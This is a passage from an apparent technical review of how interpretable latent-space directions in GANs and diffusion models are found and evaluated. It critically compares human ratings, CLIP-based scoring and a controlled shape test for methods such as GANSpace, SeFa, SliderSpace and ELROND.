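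Härkönen and colleagues found that some of the leading components mixed several concepts, as expected from the theory of right-angled axes. On StyleGAN2 faces, the second component changed both head rotation and apparent gender. Adding it only at the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Another component affected age, hairstyle and lighting, but mostly lighting when they restricted it to later layers. Many of the best-known GANSpace edits therefore combine a component with a range of layers that a person chose.

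SeFa, by Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, needs no samples. Suppose the first step of the generator is y = Wz + b, with a weight matrix W and a constant b. Steering then gives

W(z + λd) + b = y + λWd

so the change after this step is λWd for every code. SeFa looks for the unit vectors d that maximise ‖Wd‖². Setting the derivative to zero under the length constraint gives

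WᵀWd = sd

so the directions are the eigenvectors of WᵀW with the largest values of s. In StyleGAN, SeFa can also stack the weight matrices of several layers and treat them as one. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that it is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to the vectors. The objective measures how much the first step changes, and later layers may amplify that change or almost erase it.

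LatentCLR, by Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, returns to telling directions apart, but compares activations instead of finished pictures. It applies each of K directions to each code in a batch and records the change f at an inner layer. Let fᵢᵏ be the change that direction k causes for code i. The loss for this change is

ℓ = −log [Σ_{j≠i} exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼᵏ)/τ) / Σⱼ Σ_{l≠k} exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼˡ)/τ)]

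where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when one direction causes similar changes for different codes, and when different directions cause dissimilar changes. This is called contrastive learning. As with the reconstructor, two mixed directions can satisfy the objective if they are mixed in different ways. LatentCLR also has a version in which a small network computes a separate shift for each code. It found three kinds of smile on StyleGAN2 faces, but since the shift varies from face to face, it is no longer one direction in the sense of a fixed vector.

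### How many directions passed

Härkönen and colleagues explored the components with sliders, named the edits themselves and published a selection. They ran no rating study. With 512 components and 18 layers, the StyleGAN2 face model has 512 × 171 = 87,552 combinations of one component with one unbroken range of layers. A few dozen convincing edits show that good controls exist, but not how likely the next component is to be one. The researchers also show the first 20 components of several models without selection, and mixtures are easy to find among them. Six years later, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) described GANSpace directions as sometimes recognisable and often entangled, and used a newer method with named controls instead.

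Shen and Zhou took the top 50 directions from each of three groups of layers in five generators, 750 in all, and asked ten annotators how many caused an obvious change and how many were meaningful. Their table gives two counts for each group, such as 22 and 34 for the top layers of the car generator. According to the caption, the smaller count is for obvious changes and the larger for meaningful ones. That would make some directions meaningful without any obvious effect, so the labels are probably swapped. The counts total 323 and 401, so the meaningful share is 43% if the labels are swapped and 53% if the caption is right. In the bottom layers, only 60 or 61 of the 250 directions caused an obvious change, depending on the reading. The other three-quarters apparently had no visible effect at the strength the annotators saw.

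Yüksel and colleagues put the same two questions to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers judged 32 directions on BigGAN pictures of a single kind of bird, the bulbul. The paper reports that they found 82% of the directions meaningful and 80.59% obvious in their effect. Its own averages do not support this summary:

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
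| Is there an obvious change? | 17.43 | 7.43 | 5.75 |
| Is the change meaningful? | 14.37 | 10.03 | 6.21 |

The reported percentages match the number of directions that did not receive a "no", divided by 32, but the paper has swapped the two questions. The percentages therefore include as successes both "maybe" answers and the roughly 1.4 directions per worker that have no answer. Workers gave a plain "yes" to 45% of the directions when asked whether they were meaningful. Being meaningful is also a weaker requirement than Voynov and Babenko's, because a change that adds both age and glasses is still meaningful.

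The medical study, *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, had one judge, its first author, who had no formal training in reading medical images. The study applied Voynov and Babenko's method to a GAN and a variational autoencoder trained on 246,016 slices of chest CT scans, with 32 or 100 directions per run. The author named each direction from eight animations and checked the name on eight still images. The study lists eight effects, including width, rotation, breast size and position along the body, but leaves out directions too entangled to have one dominant interpretation. It doesn't report what share of directions had a dominant interpretation, and this can't be calculated from the list because several directions may produce the same effect.

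The medical study has a strength that the larger rating studies lack, because all eight effects appeared with both generators and every variant of the search, although the amount of entanglement differed. The study also compared two reconstructor designs. With 100 directions, the more accurate design produced fewer directions that the author could easily interpret.

Of these studies, only Voynov and Babenko's included random directions in the rating. Without that baseline, a share of 45% is hard to judge, because random directions passed 29% of the time on ProgGAN faces but never on anime faces. Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with GANSpace over 2,000 edits, and people preferred SeFa's change to an attribute 59% of the time. This comparison ranks the two methods on attributes both can edit, and people could prefer SeFa just as often even if most directions from both methods were entangled.

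### Building a vocabulary from descriptions

Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, allowed directions to mix several concepts and used people's descriptions to separate them. Using a BigGAN trained on scenes, they computed 20 directions for each of 64 random codes. They chose most of these directions to change the activations of a particular layer as little as possible, which tends to limit the edit to certain kinds of change. They applied all 1,280 directions to four scenes (a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a market), and Mechanical Turk workers described in their own words how the images in each of the 5,120 pairs differed. After cleaning, the descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, 1,372 of which appeared more than once.

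A typical description names several changes, such as added snow, a bluer sky and a colder look. Schwettmann and colleagues assume that the changes add up, so that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of directions for "tall", "red" and "building". Let B be a table with one row per description, one column per term, and a 1 wherever the description contains the term. Let D hold the directions that the workers described. They then find the matrix E that minimises

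‖BE − D‖² + 100‖E‖²

Each row of E is the direction for one term. The second part of the formula keeps the directions short, which matters for terms that appear in few descriptions. The method is no longer purely unsupervised, because the final directions depend on human descriptions, but nobody had to list the concepts in advance.

New workers then saw an original picture and four edited versions, and chose the one that matched a term. On new codes for the same type of scene, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For about 6% of the terms, they did no better than chance. Among frequent terms, colours and other attributes were easier to recognise (79%) than objects (64%) or changes in geometry (47%). When Schwettmann and colleagues learned the directions from one type of scene and tested them on another, accuracy fell to 39%. The paper calls this a majority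 of the time, but 39% is less than half, though still above chance.

This tests a name better than asking the people who supplied it. But it does not test whether the direction also changes other things. A worker can pick the picture with added snow even if the edit also darkens the sky and removes a window.

Schwettmann and colleagues also argue that unsupervised methods can miss changes that people would notice at once, such as a market becoming more festive. No PCA component is guaranteed to correspond to "festive". A full set of components can reproduce any shift by adding several together, so some combination could still make the market more festive. But if no single component isolates that change, a person trying them one at a time would never see it.

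They collected ten descriptions for each of 600 directions from three sources. Descriptions of their own directions contained 3,156 distinct words, compared with 2,975 for GANSpace directions and 2,316 for random ones. They also used a language model to measure how similar in meaning different workers' descriptions of the same direction were. Their own directions scored 0.393, random ones 0.375 and GANSpace directions 0.343, so people agreed less about GANSpace directions than about random ones. On a simpler measure of shared wording, though, random directions scored highest and their own lowest.

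The comparison is also somewhat unfair to GANSpace because it applied every component to the whole code at strength 6, whereas Härkönen and colleagues restrict components to certain layers and adjust the strength. On StyleGAN2 faces, they found that the first ten or so components work up to about two standard deviations, while a later one for the roundness of the face still works at 20. A single strength may therefore be too high for some components and too low for others. The results support the claim that PCA's individual components are often not the changes people find natural to describe, but they do not measure how many concepts PCA misses.

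### Rebuilding a picture with the controls

All the ratings so far rely on what people report after looking at pictures. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could use the controls. A participant sees a starting picture, a target picture and one slider or button set for each number in the code. They try to make the first picture match the second closely enough, and may skip the task after a fixed time. If each slider changes one thing, they can correct the size, then the position, then the rotation, but if the sliders are entangled, correcting the position may also change the size.

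The first experiments used simple shapes and curves whose true factors were known, and 90 Mechanical Turk workers took part across several versions of the test. On the shapes, participants completed 75% of the tasks with a generator controlled by the true factors, 51% with a variational autoencoder and 15% with an ordinary autoencoder, which mixes the factors heavily. On the curves, the figures were 83%, 63% and 34%.

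Ross and colleagues compared this with a test of one dimension at a time, in which participants looked at example pictures and judged whether a hidden number was low, medium or high. This test did not reliably separate good controls from bad ones. On the curves, with one way of showing the examples, people scored higher with the ordinary autoencoder (81%) than with the true factors (65%). Participants who talked through their reasoning said they matched similar-looking pictures without working out what the control did. Some true factors were also unfairly hard to judge. For example, a shape with a "high" rotation of nearly a full turn looks the same as one with a "low" rotation that has hardly turned.

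The test differs from Voynov and Babenko's, which asked people directly whether a change was consistent and affected only one factor. But both tests show one direction at a time, and neither requires people to deal with unwanted side effects, as interactive reconstruction does.

In a second experiment, 105 workers reconstructed handwritten digits. The completion rate was 38% for the ordinary autoencoder with five dimensions, 51% for a GAN trained to have separable controls, and 73% for a model that had used digit labels. The true gaps may be larger, because the analysis left out anyone who completed no tasks, and more people dropped out with the hardest models. In a related study, eight of the ten students said that the numerical match did not always agree with how similar the pictures looked. Nobody can handle 512 sliders at once, so testing a large GAN this way would require choosing a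 small subset first, and the results would again depend on that choice.

### Names given after the fact

People usually name a direction after seeing some examples, and the examples affect the name. Härkönen and colleagues describe a BigGAN direction that makes pictures bluer, which looks like winter in some classes and night in others. Someone who tried it on only one class could give it a sensible name that doesn't fit another. Their "wrinkles" edit ages adults but has no significant effect on a child, and their edit for a sportier car also puts the car on an open road. The names fairly describe the most visible change in most pictures, but they leave out the exceptions and side effects.

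Shen and Zhou labelled one of SeFa's directions "eyeglasses", but the name was plainly wrong. They checked the direction with an attribute classifier, which automatically scores images for traits such as glasses, gender and age. The direction raised the glasses score by only 0.09, but the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. They concluded that SeFa had found no separate direction for glasses. Older people wore glasses more often in the training photographs, and glasses alone change too little of the picture to rank highly in SeFa's objective.

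Asking people to name an edit without showing them a proposed name avoids part of this problem. *Explaining in Style* (2021) showed people four animations of an edit and asked for the most prominent change in one to four words. For the leading edit in a model of perceived age, everyone used the word "glasses". For all but one of the edits, the descriptions all shared at least one word. The agreement is strong, but the method picks edits that change a classifier's output, so the classifier had already steered the search towards certain attributes.

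*CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) ran a similar test on six edits that already had automatic labels. Three workers gave three words for each of 342 pairs of faces. A program merged words with similar meanings, and the researchers then decided by hand which fitted the expected label. This manual step reintroduces some of the bias that blind naming was supposed to remove.

People may also understand a direction without agreeing on its name. In Ross and colleagues' study of digits, the students' labels for one control included "rotate", "ccw" (counterclockwise) and "LR Skew". If only matching words counted as agreement, these labels would count as disagreement. One student could feel what some controls did but complained that there was no "agreed upon word" for it.

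An average rating also hides disagreement among raters. A score of 0.5 for a set of directions could mean that all the raters saw a clear effect in the same half of the directions, or that every direction split the raters evenly. Voynov and Babenko, Yüksel and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all summarise their ratings as averages, which cannot distinguish the two cases.

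## Automatic scoring: directions in diffusion models judged by other models

Studies of diffusion models rely less on human ratings than the GAN studies did. A search can return 100 directions for a single subject, and testing each on 200 pictures gives 20,000 pictures to judge. Researchers therefore leave most of the judging to other neural networks. Each network responds only to some kinds of change, and sometimes the network that scores the directions also helped find them.

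### Directions in the U-Net's bottleneck

A GAN code has a few hundred numbers, whereas the starting noise of a diffusion model can be as large as the picture, and the network runs again at every denoising step. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, proposed editing the U-Net's bottleneck instead, which they named h-space. They reported that a shift there has a similar effect on different pictures and at different denoising steps. A denoising step has the form

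x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} P_t + D_t

where P_t is the current estimate of the finished picture and D_t points back towards the noise. Kwon and colleagues add the shift only when they compute P_t, because the same shift in D_t would partly cancel it. They chose their shifts with text prompts and CLIP, so this was not yet unsupervised discovery.

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, searched h-space without labels. In their face model, a picture has 196,608 numbers and the bottleneck has 32,768. They generated many faces, ran PCA on the bottleneck vectors separately for each denoising step, and joined the first components of all steps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on. Some of these directions turned the head or changed apparent gender, age or smile. Random shifts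 of the same length barely altered the face, and longer ones quickly ruined it. PCA therefore finds something that random search does not, although the paper shows selected faces and has no rating study. In models of churches and bedrooms, the effects of the first five components were harder to interpret.

The smile was the only local change that PCA found. For finer edits, Haas and colleagues look for the bottleneck shifts that most alter the predicted noise for one picture. These are the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian ∂ε/∂h, which records how each output number responds to each bottleneck number. These shifts closed eyes, opened mouths and raised eyebrows, and had similar effects on other faces. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) also derives local directions from the model's geometry, but applies them to the noisy picture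 itself.

The bottleneck controls only part of the picture. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck vectors of two faces, features such as gender moved with them, but the backgrounds stayed. An h-space direction may therefore leave the background unchanged because the layer has little effect on it, not because the direction has a single meaning.

Later studies differ on how stable h-space is across denoising steps. *Decoding Diffusion* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2024) found that vectors sampled directly from h-space were noisy and inconsistent between steps, though a carefully trained shift can work at all of them. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), a study of style transfer, clusters of vectors for different artists stayed apart at all four noise levels shown. Both results can be true, because clusters can stay separate while the vectors within them vary.

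### Searching text-to-image models

Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, took the search to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They start with about 100 unlabelled pictures of one subject, such as faces, and learn up to 100 vectors d₁, …, d_K that take the place of the prompt. The effect of d_k on noisy picture n is the change in predicted noise compared with an empty prompt ∅:

Δ_kⁿ = ε(xₙ, d_k) − ε(xₙ, ∅)

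The loss for vector j is

ℓ = −log [Σ_{a≠b} exp(sim(Δ_jᵃ, Δ_jᵇ)/τ) / Σ_a Σ_{i≠j} exp(sim(Δ_jᵃ, Δ_iᵃ)/τ)]

This is LatentCLR's contrastive loss applied to predicted noise, except that it compares different vectors only on the same picture. To edit a picture, the program adds λΔ to the prediction at chosen denoising steps. The learned vector d is the same for every picture, but the change it adds varies.

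With K = 10 vectors, the search found mostly broad changes such as race, age and weight, and the edits were slightly more entangled. With 50 or 100 vectors, it also found changes to lipstick, chins and eyebrows. This agrees with Voynov and Babenko's explanation that a few directions are easy to tell apart even when each mixes several concepts. Dalva and Yanardag used the same random seed throughout, so their experiments do not show whether a different seed would give the same directions.

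Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, use CLIP in the search itself. CLIP also has an image encoder, which its training matched to the text encoder so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The researchers generate about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", convert them to CLIP vectors and run PCA. For each component v they then train a slider, which is a small adjustable addition to the generator's cross-attention weights. If φ is the CLIP vector of the picture without the slider and φ′ the vector with it, the loss is

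1 − cos(φ′ − φ, v)

A slider thus changes weights instead of adding a vector inside the generator, and the fixed vector v is in CLIP's space. The method produces 64 sliders in under two hours on one graphics processor. The loss constrains only the effect on CLIP's vector, so a slider can also make changes that barely alter that vector. The components are perpendicular in CLIP's space, but perpendicular components can still mix concepts, as in the bear example.

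### What the scorers can miss

An attribute classifier gives a probability for each attribute on a fixed list. Haas and colleagues used one with 40 facial attributes to select labelled examples, then built further directions from those examples. Such a classifier cannot identify a change that is not on its list, and a list of facial attributes cannot be used for images of churches.

CLIP can act as a classifier for any phrase. To score glasses, Haas and colleagues used it to compare each picture with "A person wearing glasses" and "A person". Their labelled glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.32, but it also raised age by 0.68 and gender by 0.66. They then removed the part of the direction that lay along the other attributes' directions. The glasses score now rose by 0.38, age by 0.13 and gender by 0.07, but the increase in the hat score grew from 0.14 to 0.36. Scoring only glasses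 would have missed this side effect. The higher hat score could mean that hats appeared in the pictures, or that CLIP associates hats with something else that changed. Scores can also reach a ceiling. Four of the five original directions raised the gender score by 0.66, perhaps because CLIP classified almost every edited face as the same gender.

Dalva and Yanardag made a similar table for five of their edits. The "child" edit raised the child score by 32.8 points but lowered the score for "Indian" by 37.7. It also raised the lipstick score by 11.7, slightly more than the lipstick edit did. They call the edits disentangled overall and attribute the effect on race to biases in Stable Diffusion. The scorer may share those biases, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a CLIP text encoder. Fifty people also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the edits avoided unwanted changes. NoiseCLR ranked first of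 five methods but averaged only 3.05.

Distance measures estimate how different two pictures look. Gandikota and colleagues used one called DreamSim, which is designed to match human judgements of similarity. When they turned on three of 32 sliders at random for each picture, the pictures varied more by this measure than the generator's ordinary output. But a distance gives only the size of a change, and entangled sliders or artefacts would also add variety. Other studies treat a small distance as a good result, because they use it to measure how well an edit preserves the original. Dalva and Yanardag use a distance called LPIPS this way, so an edit that changes nothing gets the best possible score. They write that their method consistently scored better than its rivals, but for age it scored 0.17, worse than two rivals at 0.10 and 0.11.

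Question-answering scores use a model that answers questions about images to check whether a picture matches a text. VQAScore uses a single yes-or-no question about whether the picture shows what the text describes, while TIFA uses several questions about the objects, attributes and relationships in the text. Both check only what the text mentions, so if the text is "a man with glasses" and the edit also turns his hair grey, every answer can still be yes. The score is also high if he was already wearing glasses before the edit, and detecting this requires scoring the original too.

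Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can also name a direction or decide whether it is worth keeping. Gandikota and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of pictures and asked what each slider changed. They report that its labels were not always accurate. For the prompt "scientist", it labelled one slider "Black Lab Technician", although the pictures did not clearly show a technician rather than a scientist. A short label can also leave out side effects, as can a name that a person gives a direction after finding it.

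### RankT2I starts from the names

Allada and Yanardag (2026), in *RankT2I*, turn the problem round. They ask GPT-5 for a long list of possible edits to a subject, such as "Make the ruins at sunrise". An existing editing model then applies each edit to five pictures, and CLIP helps decide which edits worked. The editability of a phrase t is the average of

[CLIP(edited, t) − CLIP(original, t)] × CLIP(edited, original)

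Suppose an edit raises a picture's similarity to "sunset" from 0.20 to 0.28, and the two pictures have a similarity of 0.9. The score is 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. An edit that changes nothing scores zero. One that swaps in a different picture with a better sunset might gain 0.10 on the first factor but have an image similarity of only 0.5, for a score of 0.05. (These numbers are invented.)

The program then picks a set S of phrases that maximises

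Σ_{t∈S} [αR(t) + βE(t)] + λ Σ_u max_{t∈S} s(t, u)

R is the average CLIP similarity between the edited pictures and the phrase, and E is editability. The last term sums each candidate phrase u's similarity to the closest phrase in S, which favours a varied selection. But s compares the wording of the phrases, not the pictures, so two differently worded edits that look alike could both be selected.

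To compare RankT2I with NoiseCLR and SliderSpace, Allada and Yanardag took 25 directions per method and generated 200 pictures for each. They tested all three methods on Stable Diffusion, but only RankT2I and SliderSpace on FLUX.

| Generator | Method | Similarity among pictures (lower is more varied) | CLIP text match | TIFA | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | NoiseCLR | 0.844 | 0.238 | 0.340 | 0.548 |
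| Stable Diffusion | SliderSpace | 0.868 | 0.236 | 0.387 | 0.524 |
| Stable Diffusion | RankT2I | 0.780 | 0.260 | 0.608 | 0.818 |
| FLUX | SliderSpace | 0.921 | 0.254 | 0.346 | 0.674 |
| FLUX | RankT2I | 0.841 | 0.284 | 0.716 | 0.921 |

The example pictures also show near-duplicates. The first three NoiseCLR directions for faces all appear to add a green tie to the same man, and two SliderSpace directions for landscapes both add rows to a field of grass. NoiseCLR's loss is supposed to push directions apart, but it compares predicted noise, which can differ even when the finished pictures look alike to a person. Voynov and Babenko's large sets also contained duplicates. The comparison also depends on the strengths and denoising steps that Allada and Yanardag chose for the rival methods.

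Scores in the last three columns are not directly comparable across methods. For RankT2I, the text in the test is the instruction that produced the edit. NoiseCLR and SliderSpace have no such text, so GPT-5 captioned their edited pictures afterwards, and a consistent direction can score badly because its caption was poor. RankT2I had also discarded edits that CLIP rated as poor matches for their text, a filter the other two methods lack.

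A rougher but fairer comparison uses edits that Allada and Yanardag drew at random from the list of names, without checking whether they worked. On Stable Diffusion, these edits scored well above both NoiseCLR and SliderSpace on VQAScore (0.697), but on TIFA (0.336) they scored about the same as NoiseCLR and below SliderSpace. On FLUX, they scored below SliderSpace on VQAScore (0.616 against 0.674) and above it on TIFA (0.429 against 0.346). The pictures came from separate runs, and RankT2I's own scores differ between them, so small gaps mean little. Still, much of RankT2I's lead seems to come from choosing edits that work, and these results give no clear evidence that unlabelled directions are less interpretable than untested names.

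RankT2I is useful for finding out which edits a given model can make. In the paper's examples, a dress can become hot pink but does not get a tulip hem. The method took 43 minutes to find 100 edits on Stable Diffusion, compared with 392 minutes for SliderSpace and 1,117 for NoiseCLR. But it cannot find a change missing from GPT-5's list, whereas a search without labels might.

### Controls from a GAN or an image encoder

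*GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes its controls from StyleGAN2, where single channels often have a clear local effect. An unsupervised method groups channels with similar effects, and a vision-language model keeps the groups that look meaningful. The researchers then rebuild a real photograph with the GAN and make a second version with one channel changed. They add the same noise to both versions and record both bottleneck vectors in a diffusion model. The difference between the two vectors shows what the edit does in h-space. They use the rebuilt version as the baseline because comparing the edited version with the original photograph would also pick up the GAN's reconstruction errors. Finally, they train one network to predict the h-space shift for any photograph, channel and denoising step.

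The shift is a rotation, because plain addition changes the length of the bottleneck vector h:

‖h + λd‖² = ‖h‖² + 2λ⟨h, d⟩ + λ²‖d‖²

Adding a shift λd to h makes the vector longer even when the two are at right angles, by about 12% if λd is half as long as h. The U-Net also has connections that bypass the bottleneck, and the size of the vectors they carry normally correlates with the length of h. Sun and colleagues explain that breaking this relation causes visible artefacts. A direction in h-space that looks like an artefact may therefore be a meaningful change added in the wrong way.

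On photographs of faces, GeoNaviDiff scored 0.76 on a measure of how selectively each control represents one factor, and the next best method scored 0.61. It also led on animal faces (0.73 against 0.57) and cars (0.69 against 0.62). On human faces, its FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, was 26.8, against 53.9 for Kwon and colleagues' method (lower is better). These results show that a diffusion model can carry out clean edits, but not that an unsupervised search of h-space would find them, because the GAN supplied the controls and a vision-language model had already filtered them. The selectivity score also depends on a list of factors for each data set, so it has the same limits as an attribute classifier.

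In *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) train a diffusion model that takes a vector from the image encoder DINO instead of a text prompt. They run PCA on these 768-number vectors and use the components to steer the model. On faces, some components changed forehead size, hair length or background colour, but the researchers found them less disentangled and harder to interpret than GAN directions. The evidence is preliminary because the paper shows only example pictures at a single strength and gives no scores. The weaker result could partly be due to a poor choice of strength, as it was in the comparison with GANSpace.

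### Axes from CLIP, scores from CLIP

SliderSpace uses CLIP to find the axes, set the training target and measure how well the edited pictures fit the prompt. Sliders are trained to move pictures along a CLIP component, so a good CLIP score cannot show that the generator itself organises its pictures along that axis. Skierś and colleagues measured a mismatch between CLIP's geometry and the generator's, and report that directions taken from the generator cover more of what it can draw.

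Gandikota and colleagues partly address this by changing the encoder. With DINO-v2 in place of CLIP, the sliders gave similar variety and a similar fit to the prompt, but these are totals over many pictures and do not show whether the two encoders led to the same sliders. With FaceNet, a face-recognition network, the search found finer facial changes, which suggests that the encoder affects the result. Those sliders, trained on "person", also worked for "police", "athlete" and even "dog", so their effects were not limited to the pictures used in the search.

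Another experiment removed the CLIP encoder and applied the method directly to the generator's output. The resulting sliders mostly changed colour, texture and shape instead of meaning. This could mean either that CLIP is needed to bring out meanings the generator already has, or that CLIP determines which of the generator's many possible changes count as meaningful. In both cases, a working slider shows that the generator can make the change, but not that the change is one of its basic units.

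Human judgements avoid this circularity. People judged SliderSpace's grids of pictures more diverse than the unmodified generator's 72% of the time and more useful 66% of the time. But each picture used three random sliders, so people weren't judging whether a single slider had a single meaning.

Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence that CLIP's judgements can match the generator's internal vectors. They had ChatGPT-4 write descriptions of men and women in ten professions, then removed the gendered words and compared the bottleneck vectors before and after. In general, where the neutral description was closer to the male version than to the female one, CLIP classified fewer of the resulting pictures as female, down to 1.67% for engineers, construction workers and pilots. The pattern did not always hold, as doctors had a larger gap than chefs but far more female pictures (45% against 12%).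 Gender is also a broad distinction, so agreement on it is weak evidence about subtle directions.

Allada and Yanardag's comparison allows a more direct check because it measures variety with both CLIP and InceptionV3, an older image classifier. If SliderSpace mainly described CLIP, its advantage should shrink under InceptionV3. On Stable Diffusion, SliderSpace beat NoiseCLR on a CLIP-based measure of variety, 16.5 to 13.9, but lost on the same kind of measure with InceptionV3, 33.0 to 34.3. This fits the objection, but SliderSpace also lost on the other CLIP-based measure, the average similarity between pictures, so the result is inconclusive.

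## A test with known factors, and the same method on large models

Nobody has a list of the directions that Stable Diffusion ought to contain, so the studies of diffusion models above could not check their results against a correct answer. To make such a check possible, Skierś and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on drawings of shapes whose factors they had chosen, and tested whether their method, ELROND, recovered those factors. They then ran ELROND on SDXL, its faster version SDXL-DMD, and FLUX Schnell, where the true factors are unknown.

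### From two pictures to a change in one word

ELROND uses the variety that a single prompt already produces. Take two pictures generated from "A picture of a bear", with compressed versions xᵢ and xⱼ. The program adds noise ε to the first:

z = αxᵢ + σε

where α and σ set the proportions of picture and noise. Let e be the vector for "bear", with all other token vectors held fixed. The network predicts the noise, and removing that prediction gives an estimate of the clean picture:

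f(e) = (z − σ ε_θ(z, t, e)) / α

In a well-trained network, f(e) is close to the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced z under this prompt. The program measures how far this estimate is from the second picture:

L(e) = ‖f(e) − xⱼ‖²

Let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂f/∂e, which records how each number in the estimate responds to each number in e. By the chain rule, the gradient of L is

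g = 2Jᵀ(f(e) − xⱼ)

The loss rises fastest along g, so a small step along −g moves the estimate towards the second bear without changing the generator.

The gradient leaves out changes that the word cannot make. If some change v to the token vector has no effect on the estimate, then Jv = 0, and

gᵀv = 2(f(e) − xⱼ)ᵀJv = 0

so g has no component along v. With enough pairs, the gradients should span all the small changes to e that alter what the prompt produces. Skierś and colleagues call this space of changes the concept's tangent space.

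The gradient, however, exaggerates whatever the word controls most strongly. Suppose a unit step in one coordinate of e changes the fur by 3 units, a unit step in another changes the age by 1, and the two bears differ by one unit in both fur and age. The gradient step towards the second bear is then proportional to (3, 1), so it changes the fur by 9 units for every unit of age. PCA on many such gradients would tend to rank fur first, even if the bears varied just as much in age.

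Restricting the gradient to one token determines which vector the edit changes, but the loss still compares whole pictures. If the vector for "bear" affects whether there is snow on the ground, snow can become part of a "bear" direction.

An earlier method with labelled contrasts gives some idea of how well the restriction works. Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, also add directions to single token vectors, but learn them from contrasting prompts such as "a young person" and "an old person". In one experiment, they used a single target picture to learn a change to every token in a prompt, then kept only the part for one subject. The edit changed that subject and very little else in the picture. But when they changed the age of a woman sitting on a sofa, the sofa and the plants behind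 her changed too. They attributed this to correlations the generator had learned, and reduced it by starting the edit a few denoising steps late.

On the large models, Skierś and colleagues generate 10,000 pictures and compute 10,000 gradients for each concept, all at the highest noise level. Very little of the first picture survives at that level, so f(e) is closer to a blurry average of what the prompt can produce than to the first bear. The gradients therefore mostly describe how individual pictures differ from the average. In an earlier version of the paper, they recommended 30,000 gradients because smaller samples gave more directions missing from a reference set computed from 50,000.

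The choice of loss could also matter, because a squared distance compares the pictures location by location and treats a bear standing further left as a very different bear. On 200 pairs, Skierś and colleagues tried a loss that lines up the two subjects before comparing them. The edited pictures came no closer to their targets (a DreamSim distance of 0.412, against 0.411 for the plain loss), and two losses that ignored location did worse, at 0.444 and 0.453. But edited pictures score better on this test when they match the target's layout, so it cannot show whether the plain loss mixes position with other attributes.

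The last step breaks the gradients into directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, then adds one of these directions to the token's vector.

### Squares, triangles and circles

Each picture in the controlled test is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one shape, with attributes such as size, colour and position. Instead of a prompt, the model receives a short list of numbers. Three select the shape and the others control its attributes. A linear map turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, which takes the place of the token vector.

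Each attribute number runs from 0 to 1 and sets a range of values instead of an exact one. At 0.5, the model should draw the attribute from a wide range around the middle. As the number moves towards 0 or 1, the range shifts in that direction and narrows to a single value. This imitates how "a cat" allows any size, while "a big cat" allows a narrower range of sizes.

Squares vary in three ways, triangles in four and circles in six. Skierś and colleagues assume the model has learned its data well, in which case the linear map gives the exact true subspace for each shape. They collected 10,000 gradients at each of 20 noise levels to find how many dimensions the gradients filled.

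For this they used VAEase, a variational autoencoder that Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*. Its encoder gives each number in the code a mean and a spread σ. During training, σ ends up near 0 for the numbers the decoder uses and about 1 for the rest, which carry only noise. VAEase multiplies each number by 1 − σ before decoding, so the useful numbers pass through almost unchanged and the others shrink to nearly zero. Counting the useful ones gives an estimate of the dimension. An ordinary variational autoencoder tends to shut a noisy number off for every input, whereas VAEase can use it for one input and not for another. Lu and colleagues proved that the best solutions recover the dimensions of certain kinds of structured data, though training may not reach such a solution.

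| Shape | True dimensions | Estimated dimensions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

Recall is the share of the true subspace that PCA recovered, and precision is the share of the recovered subspace that lies in the true one. The figures fit a standard measure of overlap, ‖UᵀV‖², where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the true subspace and the columns of V do the same for the recovered one. This is the sum of the squared dot products between the columns of U and those of V. Dividing it by the true dimension gives recall, and dividing it by the recovered dimension gives precision. For the circle, the overlap is 0.968 × 6 = 5.81, and 5.81/8 = 0.726, as in the table.

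These are good results. A random three-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space would have an average recall of only 3/64, or about 0.05, on the square. Even the circle's precision is close to its maximum of 6/8 = 0.75, because the six true dimensions can fill at most six of the subspace's eight dimensions.

### The right subspace with the wrong axes

Neither measure depends on which axes PCA chose within the subspace. Rotating the recovered axes replaces V with VR, where R is a rotation matrix, and

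‖UᵀVR‖² = ‖UᵀV‖²

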